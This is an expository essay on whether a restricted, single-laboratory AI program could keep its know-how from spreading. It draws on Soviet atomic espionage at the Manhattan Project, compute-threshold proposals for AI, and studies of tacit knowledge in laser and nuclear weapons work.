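# How Know-How and Research Results Spread out of Restricted Research Programs

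## What a restricted program holds and how it can get out

A restricted program is research that only approved people or sites may do, or whose results may not circulate freely. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, which ran at a few guarded sites. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have proposed something similar for the most advanced artificial intelligence. Governments would ban the work except at one or a few licensed laboratories.

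A restricted program can weaken its own restriction, because some of what its researchers discover will be what people elsewhere need to do the forbidden work. Suppose the law bans training powerful AI systems outside the approved site, and the ban works mainly because training takes a warehouse full of scarce equipment. If the site's researchers learn to train such systems with a tenth of the equipment, and the discovery gets out, far more people will be able to break the ban.

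### What can get out

At least four different things can leave a restricted program, and they are worth very different amounts to whoever receives them.

The smallest piece of knowledge a restricted program holds is that something can be done. After the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, every government knew that such a weapon was possible. Governments still had to find out how to build one, but they no longer risked spending years and a fortune on something that could not work.

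An explicit method is worth more. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down and copy, such as a drawing, a formula or the code for training an AI model. Whoever copies it gets all of it, and the owner may never notice.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has completed many long training runs can often tell from small signs that one is going wrong, but would struggle to explain how in writing.

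The program may also lose a finished product, such as a working device or, in AI, the file that holds a trained model. A thief can use the file without understanding how the model was made.

A single discovery often exists in several of these forms at once. A study for the American research organization RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads. A spy can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk, so protecting only one of them leaves the others exposed.

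### The routes out, and what an outsider still needs

People are the most obvious route. A spy inside the program passes material to a foreign government or a competitor. Departing staff take what they know to their next employer, often without meaning to betray anyone. They matter most for tacit knowledge, which is hard to transfer without the person who has it.

Results also get out through official publication, without anyone breaking a rule. The program's managers release a result because other scientists need it, because they owe the public an account, or because it looks harmless, though they can misjudge whether it is.

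Outsiders can also infer a program's methods from its product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's test scores, answers and response speed may partly reveal its design, while some training tricks leave no visible trace. They consider the idea behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, easy to spot from outside. A program that lets the public use its product therefore reveals something about its methods even if security at the site is perfect.

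In independent rediscovery, an outsider reaches the same result without receiving it from the program. Guards and background checks can't prevent this because nothing leaks. Rediscovery depends on how many capable outsiders are still looking, and a general prohibition might reduce that number.

These routes combine easily. A rival might learn from a product that something is possible, hire one former employee, and work out the rest, without any single step looking like a serious breach.

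An outsider who obtains the knowledge still needs materials or computing power, money and skilled people to build the thing. A state with good drawings of an atomic bomb cannot build one without nuclear material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise point out that a stolen AI training recipe is of little use to a group without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though the group could sell it to someone richer. How much protection this gives depends on what it takes to make an AI model.

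### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The model gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written by hand. Training runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong.

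According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and gives the model a broad base of information. Developers then refine the model in post-training by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Post-training takes less computing but much more human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

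All that spending produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train, and can train it further for their own purposes.

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation, such as a multiplication, is one FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. They would need more than thirty years to perform 10^27 FLOP, while a hundred thousand would need nearly four months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak.

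Researchers keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by finding better network designs, ways to choose data and training procedures. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Someone who has an insight can apply it to every model they build afterwards, though they cannot run it as they could a stolen model.

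A developer can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights or the methods behind it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not directly advance the best models, but it helps abilities spread, even from models whose owners keep the weights secret.

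### A single laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) described the most extreme version of the licensed laboratory, in which one consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition; one that they quote is a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". The consortium would work in a single secure facility, which member states would support jointly. Outside it, a global moratorium would forbid training runs above a set size, which they suggested should be 10^24 FLOP. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would stay legal.

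The whole scheme depends on controlling computing power, because every AI system needs chips, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to most AI developers, already track how much their customers use, so Hausenloy and colleagues would have governments require these companies to block oversized training runs. Member states would also control exports of AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The number of possible violators looked small in 2023. The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

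A limit on computing works only while computing remains a good guide to what a model can do. Hausenloy and colleagues concede this and propose lowering the threshold over time. If an insight cuts the computing needed for some ability by a factor of ten, a legal run just under 10^24 FLOP yields what used to take 10^25, and regulators have to lower the threshold to 10^23 to restore the original limit. Each such change brings more machines, and more ordinary businesses, under the ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects AI to keep improving under a cap on computing, through better data and algorithms. If the best researchers work at the laboratory, its own discoveries could become a main source of pressure to lower the threshold.

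Hausenloy and colleagues argue that "with sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret," and they propose several measures to prevent leaks. The facility would have no internet connection. Staff would go through background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and compartmentalization would limit each person to the information their own task requires. Staff could be imprisoned for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they leave.

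Their evidence for that sentence is the Manhattan Project. They say the US military kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946, although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This overstates the secrecy. The American public learned of the bomb in August 1945. Keeping a secret from a rival state is also much harder than keeping it from newspapers, and by August 1945 Soviet intelligence had had sources inside the project for years.

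They also point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of controlling a technology by concentrating it in one place. The comparison fits equipment better than knowledge. CERN publishes its results, but outsiders cannot repeat its experiments because they have no comparable collider, whereas AI chips are on sale around the world.

The consortium could not keep everything to itself, either. Member states would join partly for the benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first of these to be scientific breakthroughs, perhaps in medicine, which the consortium would share after checking that they pose no safety risk. Deciding whether to share safety findings is harder. For example, consortium researchers might try to rely less on opaque networks by finding ways to get the same ability from smaller ones. If they released the technique, developers elsewhere could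 apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. Such a finding is called dual-use because it serves safety but also helps build more capable or more dangerous systems. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the consortium vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, but they do not say who would do the vetting or by what standard.

They also acknowledge that centralization and secrecy could slow safety research, which probably goes faster when many groups try different approaches. A network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories would ease that problem but be harder to secure.

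### Who favors a restricted AI program, and why

Many supporters fear that developers will build AI beyond human control before anyone knows how to make it safe. Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, has continued to argue for the consortium. Miotti (2025), *Taking control*, proposed three tiers, in which developers could work freely below a lower threshold, would need a regulator's oversight above it, and would have to stop at a global cap that only the consortium could exceed. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people, for 20 years while states build lasting institutions to oversee AI. By September 2026, Miotti was calling for an outright ban on superintelligence (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

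The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, would rather stop frontier development altogether. In its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor an international halt that might last decades. They treat a highly secure, monitored project as a possible exception, but researchers still have to work out its conditions. They worry that better algorithms will gradually make ordinary hardware dangerous. They also think this danger might shrink, because ideas may get harder to find and years of private research may leave public knowledge far behind the frontier. The second reason applies only if that research stays private. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda accordingly lists limits on publishing algorithmic improvements among the means of enforcing a halt, and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent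 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict some of the research itself.

Others care as much about who ends up in control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively backs a coalition of democratic countries that would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside a joint project. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the consortium's. A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments and make the weights easier to protect, while shared ownership would make it less likely that one country controls superintelligence. The note's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that behaves as its developers intend. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants more serious study of merging the leading efforts into one secure and transparent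 project, a "CERN for AI".

Some people with similar worries would let more organizations do the work. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly. Under that plan, the sensitive knowledge would be in many places from the start.

In another RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Secrecy may have the same limit. The important questions for a licensed laboratory are therefore whether it could keep its findings from enabling development outside and, if only temporarily, for how long.

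## Espionage: what Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project and how much it helped

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. The two devices had virtually the same design, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history.

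Historians can trace much of the stolen information from the people who took it to the people who used it. Some Russian archives opened after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1995 the United States released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had read. Historians know far more about the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service (it had other names in the 1940s), than about its military rival, the GRU. Historians still disagree about how much the theft helped.

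### Who had access

Most of the work of building the bombs went into producing their enriched uranium or plutonium at very large plants. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Its simpler design fired one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. That method fails with plutonium, which is easier to obtain, so the laboratory developed implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core inward.

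Klaus Fuchs had the best access to this work. He was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined the British bomb program and offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941. Britain sent him to the United States with a group of its scientists. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York, then in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) says that nobody understood the implosion bomb better than Fuchs, who had done much to develop it.

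Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, worked on experiments for the same bomb. He was 19 when he went on leave to New York in October 1944, found a Soviet contact and volunteered to spy. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made models of parts for the implosion device. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, worked on its firing circuits, and historians did not confirm that he was a spy until 2019.

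The Soviet Union had sources at other sites too. George Koval was born in the United States and trained as an engineer in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him. The US Army then drafted him and assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the main site for enriching uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian Haynes calls this "sheer luck". He also describes Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge from an office in New York. The KGB wanted McNutt to move to Tennessee, but he had a family and an investment in a summer resort, and he refused. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian reactor project, visited the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and told Soviet intelligence what he had learned.

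Some of the other spies remain unidentified. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret documents about the project and disappeared. Soviet intelligence tried but failed to find out who it was.

### From Los Alamos to Moscow

Security officers watched the weapons scientists and the Soviet diplomats, so a meeting between them would have stood out. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that couriers solved this problem. Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, an unremarkable chemist from Philadelphia. For their first meeting, in New York in early 1944, Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and Gold was to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers, who had inherited this plan from the GRU, complained that they could not think of a worse one.

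The spies' connection to Soviet intelligence worked, but it was fragile. When the project moved Fuchs to Los Alamos, the KGB lost track of him for months and found him again only when he visited his sister. Hall relied on Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, and later on Lona Cohen, an American communist. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes how Cohen collected papers from Hall in August 1945, then found agents searching train passengers. She hid the papers in a box of tissues and pretended to have lost her ticket, and the police handed the box back to her.

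Haynes and two co-authors later estimated that Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin spoke of about 1,000 "very pertinent" pages. The figures may not conflict, since Gordin was counting only the most useful pages. The material covered uranium enrichment methods, reactors and plant designs. Fuchs and Hall each gave the Soviet Union the implosion design.

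Gordin also said that the material came without scales or formulas, which may be fair for the factories but seems too strong for the bomb. Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, and Soviet drawings reproduced in *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project* (2012) include the basic dimensions of its body. The drawings are labeled in English, with Russian translations added. The Soviet designers lacked much of the reasoning behind the drawings. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, told the journalist Andrew Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that his team had sketches but not all the calculations.

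### How Soviet scientists used the material

Soviet intelligence learned of British plans for a bomb in 1941 from a source in the British government. In late 1942 Stalin put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of a small bomb program. By then another physicist, Georgy Flerov, had also warned Stalin after noticing that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Kurchatov read the intelligence reports but could not show them to his colleagues. The program had very little uranium and made slow progress, and for almost three years it could do little with some of the best intelligence in the world. Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima, and put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge.

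Beria feared that the documents were a trap, so a second source was especially valuable. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, but none knew that the others were spying, so where their reports agreed, Moscow had some reason to trust them. Beria still had everything checked. According to Gordin's Carnegie Council talk, Beria set up parallel laboratories to do the checking and kept a separate group of German scientists working on a bomb in case the Soviet team failed. Khariton recalled having to "do all the sums ourselves" to rule out disinformation.

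Only the heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could read the originals, and they had to sign a promise not to pass anything on. Most Soviet physicists believed for forty years that they had built the bomb without help, and Gordin describes their shock when the truth came out in the late 1980s. Even Khariton never learned where the material came from and first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him. This secrecy protected the spies but made their work less useful, since a scientist who does not know that a method has already succeeded elsewhere still has to test it.

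The few who did see the material used it mainly as a guide to what to try. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov told a senior official that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines for our research". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports that, by the scientists' own account, intelligence kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but left many questions that they had to answer themselves.

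Khariton's team was already working on its own design in 1945 and did not want to drop it. After Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership decided to copy the American bomb first because it was known to work. Peter Kapitsa, an eminent Soviet physicist, objected in a letter to Stalin that the American way was "very long and expensive". But the leading scientists could have lost their freedom or their lives if a test failed, so a proven design was attractive even if another might have been better. In 1951 the team tested a bomb of its own design, which Khariton said was much smaller than the copy and twice as powerful.

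Stolen material could also mislead. Before leaving Los Alamos, Fuchs attended a meeting on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and reported what he heard. American scientists had not yet worked out how to build one, and the ideas he passed on turned out to be wrong. The Soviet Union developed its first hydrogen bomb by a different route.

### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet program are usually one or two years, but none is based on a detailed reconstruction of how the program would have gone without spies. The Department of Energy's history says it saved "at least 12-18 months", citing two books, including David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet program. Flerov gave a similar figure, one or two years, but as a maximum, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything*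 (2017).

Other estimates of the time saved are higher. Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. He reasoned that the country already had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and that its scientists had learned much about chain reactions before the German invasion. Khariton also said two or three years. His figure deserves some weight because he had a motive to give a lower one. Retired intelligence officers were claiming in the early 1990s that spies had made the Soviet bomb, and he and Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* to refute them. But he was 89 when he gave the figure, and looking back over more than forty years.

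The Soviet team's own design was ready two years after its copy of the American bomb, which gives a rough check on how much time espionage saved. The gap could understate the saving, because building the copy taught the team things that made the second bomb easier, or overstate it, because copying took people away from their own design.

Haynes makes the largest claim. He told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviet Union learned which of the many American methods for enriching uranium and making plutonium had failed or cost too much, and could therefore build a bomb with a fraction of the money, people and time. His point about failed methods is persuasive, but his claim about time does not fit the dates. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that the Soviet crash program took four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project. The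 spies may still have saved the Soviet Union a great deal, because it had a smaller industrial base and had been devastated by the war.

Other historians think that uranium supply and construction determined how fast the Soviets could build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly secured control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin argues that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet program most. Stalin overcame these obstacles by force, using prison labor in the mines, stripping factories from occupied Europe and ignoring the hardship the effort caused ordinary people. Wellerstein likewise notes that producing the nuclear material is most of the work of making a bomb. The spies sent some information about that, but Soviet engineers had to figure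 out most of it themselves.

The dates support this view. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, and the first reactor built to produce plutonium started in June 1948. The first Soviet bomb test followed fourteen months later. Even with perfect drawings, the Soviets could not have built a bomb in 1947, because they had no plutonium to put in it. The stolen design saved time only if Soviet designers, working without it, would have finished later than the plutonium plants did. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs between its first test and its second.

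By explaining how to make a plutonium bomb work, Fuchs and Hall also helped the Soviet Union get around Groves's control of uranium. The ore available to the Soviet Union was poor, and separating enough uranium from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium.

In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin leaves open whether espionage saved the Soviets any time, because Beria's people checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify for the same reason. Espionage probably saved some time, because checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one. A year or two is a reasonable guess, though it could have been more if the Soviet designers would have gone badly wrong on their own.

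Getting the bomb even a year or two sooner may have mattered. Stalin refused North Korea's requests to invade the South until 1950. According to Haynes, one of the three reasons Stalin gave for changing his mind was that the Soviet Union now had the bomb.

### Why security failed

Most of the spies acted from conviction rather than for money, and approached Soviet intelligence themselves, according to OSTI's history. Fuchs had risked his life as a communist student in Germany. Hall said in the 1990s that he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. Wellerstein is suspicious of an explanation that came so late, but Hall gave a similar reason in 1944, according to notes from the KGB's archives. Hall's motive is a problem for anyone planning a single licensed AI laboratory, because some of its staff might object to its monopoly.

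Convictions like these were common among the people the project needed. Many American physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, and the project was hiring in a hurry. The Army also supplied technicians by matching draftees' skills to vacancies. It sent Greenglass to Los Alamos this way, although his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, had already lost a job on military electronics for being a party member. Rosenberg would have attracted attention by visiting New Mexico, so he and his wife recruited Greenglass's wife, who could go there without arousing suspicion.

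Responsibility for catching spies was divided between the Army, which guarded the project, and the FBI, which by Haynes's account took a couple of years to find out that the project existed. At one point both were following the chemist Martin Kamen without telling each other, and the two teams met in the doorway of the restaurant where he was having lunch with a Soviet officer. According to Haynes, Soviet spies were only their fourth priority, after German, Japanese and Italian ones.

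The security system did have some successes, mostly when someone met a person already under surveillance. The FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, with a known GRU officer. To stop the leak without waiting for proof, the Army called Hiskey up as a reserve officer and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. But this method could not find a volunteer spy whose courier nobody suspected. At Los Alamos, security officers read the mail and listened to telephone calls, but Wellerstein notes that they caught no spies there.

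Fuchs got into the Manhattan Project because the Americans accepted his British security clearance instead of investigating him themselves. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have members from many countries, and it would have to decide how far to trust each country's background checks.

Compartmentalization limited what some spies could learn more than others. Seborer probably knew a good deal about the firing circuit but had only a general idea of the rest. Greenglass saw the parts he machined. Fuchs, however, could not have done theoretical work on implosion without understanding how the whole device functioned. Any project will have a few people who need this kind of overall understanding, and their disloyalty does the most damage.

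The Americans identified Fuchs in 1949 through Venona, a secret effort to decode wartime Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950, and his confession led the FBI to Gold. The KGB had made the mistake of sending Gold to meet both Fuchs and Greenglass on the same trip, so Gold led investigators to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. Hall's name was in the decoded cables, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and Gold had never been his courier. The government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so prosecutors never charged him. By the time the FBI learned about Seborer, in 1955, he had moved to the Soviet Union. The threat of prison, which Hausenloy and colleagues rely on, is weaker when the best evidence is secret. These discoveries also came years after the information had reached Moscow.

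### Secrets short enough to remember

Spies had to carry plant designs and technical reports on paper, which is bulky and incriminating. But Gordin singles out one short piece of information as crucial: a gun-type bomb will not work with plutonium, so the designers must use implosion. Hall could have carried that to New York in his head and passed it on in conversation, and a search of his luggage would not have found it.

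Soviet scientists learned from the spies which design to pursue well before their first reactor ran in December 1946. They could hardly have learned this for themselves without plutonium from a reactor to study. They still had to work out how to make the design function, which took skilled physicists, explosives experts and many experiments. The information was valuable only to a country that had such people, as the Soviet Union did.

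The KGB seems to have understood that its scientists needed practical know-how more than theory. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist who had written a famous paper with Einstein, offered to help in return for a leading post in the Soviet Union. The KGB turned him down because, Haynes explains, it had enough theorists and wanted people who knew how to turn the theory into a working bomb.

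An AI laboratory would hold both kinds of secret. Model weights are like the plant designs in that nobody can memorize them, so a thief has to get a very large file past security. Cutting the internet connection and searching people at the door would help protect the weights, but neither would stop a researcher from remembering that one training method works on large models and that three others failed after months of expensive trials. A short conversation could save a competent outside team those months, if the team had the chips to use what it heard.

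## Tacit knowledge: why documents alone are often not enough

Soviet designers had drawings of a working bomb and still needed years of experiments, partly because a description of a finished device leaves out much of what its makers learned while building it. In the 1950s, the Hungarian-British chemist Michael Polanyi called this kind of learning tacit knowledge, which he summarized as "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual.

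Polanyi had a political purpose, as Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He wanted to show that governments could not plan scientific research, because officials could never possess knowledge that existed only in researchers' practice. The idea later attracted people with nearly the opposite aim. If documents do not convey skill, a government may be able to keep a technology from spreading by watching where skilled people go.

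### A laser that nobody built from the papers

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins's 1974 study of how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first operated this powerful gas laser in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. After 1970 the Canadians published papers and received visitors from all over the world. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at five laboratories in North America.

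Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Another group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser but gave up when they could not get it to run.

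Some of this was ordinary secrecy. University scientists worried that bigger laboratories would take their ideas, so they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. One of the Canadians admitted that a published article never contains enough for a reader to repeat the work. Openness would have solved that problem, but even open builders could not have told others which features mattered, because they did not know themselves. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with pieces of aluminum banister rail.

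Collins gave another example in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy component on the bench, but the wire connecting it to the laser would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the component close to the laser.

Anyone who understands that problem can write "keep this wire short", so much of the knowledge in Collins's study was unwritten but could have been written down. Some of it later was. By 1974 one journal article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although the first laboratory Collins knew of that tried to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins also chose a new, experimental field because it suited his argument, so the result may not hold as strongly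 elsewhere. But *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a similar case, in which Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals (roughly, how long they keep ringing after a knock), partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

### Bomb programs that had the documents

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a nuclear bomb depends on skills that no document fully conveys. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of the national programs. MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* includes a version of the study that presents the evidence in detail.

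The Manhattan Project is part of that evidence. By 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb so well that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, most of whom were needed because the practical problems were much harder than the physicists had expected.

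Designers in the late 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told the two sociologists that the programs could not replace judgment. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One veteran had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. The designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of judgment, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that only testing kept their judgment sound. But MacKenzie points out that the minority who favored a ban described the work the same way. He concedes that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave much less room for error than a simple bomb.

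Britain had the best start of any country that tried to copy the American design. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the 1946 Atomic Energy Act ended American cooperation, Britain still had a manual they had put together from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered the work well and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers with him. Still, the team could list the parts of the bomb but often did not know how to make them. At one point engineers used adhesive tape to fill gaps between parts they could not make to the right shape. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

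The British test came in October 1952, five years after the program began, which was longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Missing skills were only one cause of the delay. Other government departments would not release skilled workers, and Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium. The team also changed the design because it did not want a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon on board.

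In most countries, it is hard to tell how long the design work took because producing uranium or plutonium also took years. The Livermore laboratory in California, which the United States opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, did not have to produce its own material. Its staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but few of them had ever designed a weapon. Both of the bombs it tested in the spring of 1953 fizzled, and the first left its tower standing. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

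Dennis cites Livermore as an example of how hard it is for capable people to make a weapon even with full access to secret documents. The example is weaker than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and built both of its first bombs around a material that nobody had used that way before. Its failures suggest that records of old designs did not teach the staff to predict how a new one would behave, but the staff might have copied an old design without much trouble.

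Pakistan is a better test of copying, if the reports are right. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested successfully in 1966. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. MacKenzie quotes an American official who said that the design, like a recipe, did not guarantee success at the first attempt.

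Pakistan's uranium enrichment program relied on Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who learned about the process while working with the European enrichment company Urenco and then took his knowledge home. He later ran a network that sold nuclear technology to other governments. The network apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Libya gave up its program in 2003, before it had received everything or built a weapon. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for all the necessary skills. That seems likely, but the program ended too early to test it.

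The first nuclear tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have worked, as MacKenzie admits, which counts against a strong version of the argument. Missing skills slowed these programs and made them need a great many staff, but did not stop them. Dennis similarly concludes that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often at the start, spend more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

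### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi went further and argued that the world could, to some extent, "uninvent" the bomb. They reasoned that people lose skills they do not practice, and that once the last practitioners have died, nobody can recover those skills from the files alone. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, a government that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work, even with complete records.

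They qualified this a good deal. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible and which general approaches had worked, and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and from industries that use explosives. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, added that their research did not rule out a crude device, which people willing to take short cuts might build fairly quickly.

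Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has replied that so many specialties share the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons that it would survive the loss of a few dozen designers, and that it changes form more than it disappears. Metallurgists, machinists and programmers all hold part of it, and designers who can no longer test a bomb put more of what they know into computer simulations. MacKenzie and Spinardi's own caveats support much of this.

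However, knowledge can become less reliable as it changes form. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958, and some experienced designers left. According to people MacKenzie interviewed, those who remained increasingly trusted their computer programs. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons. More recent work puts less weight on skill alone. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs.

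A general prohibition on advanced AI would have a similar effect outside the licensed laboratory, because engineers barred from training large models would get out of practice. Sims's reply suggests that the loss of skill would be slow and incomplete. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, would keep narrow AI systems legal, and the people who build them would still use many of the same skills.

### When equipment replaces skill

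Skills can also stop mattering because manufacturers build them into a product. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method biologists routinely use to copy DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Companies later standardized the process and sold machines for it, so a newcomer now only needs to learn how to use the machine. Particle accelerators have a similar history. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley, whereas today even factories can buy an accelerator.

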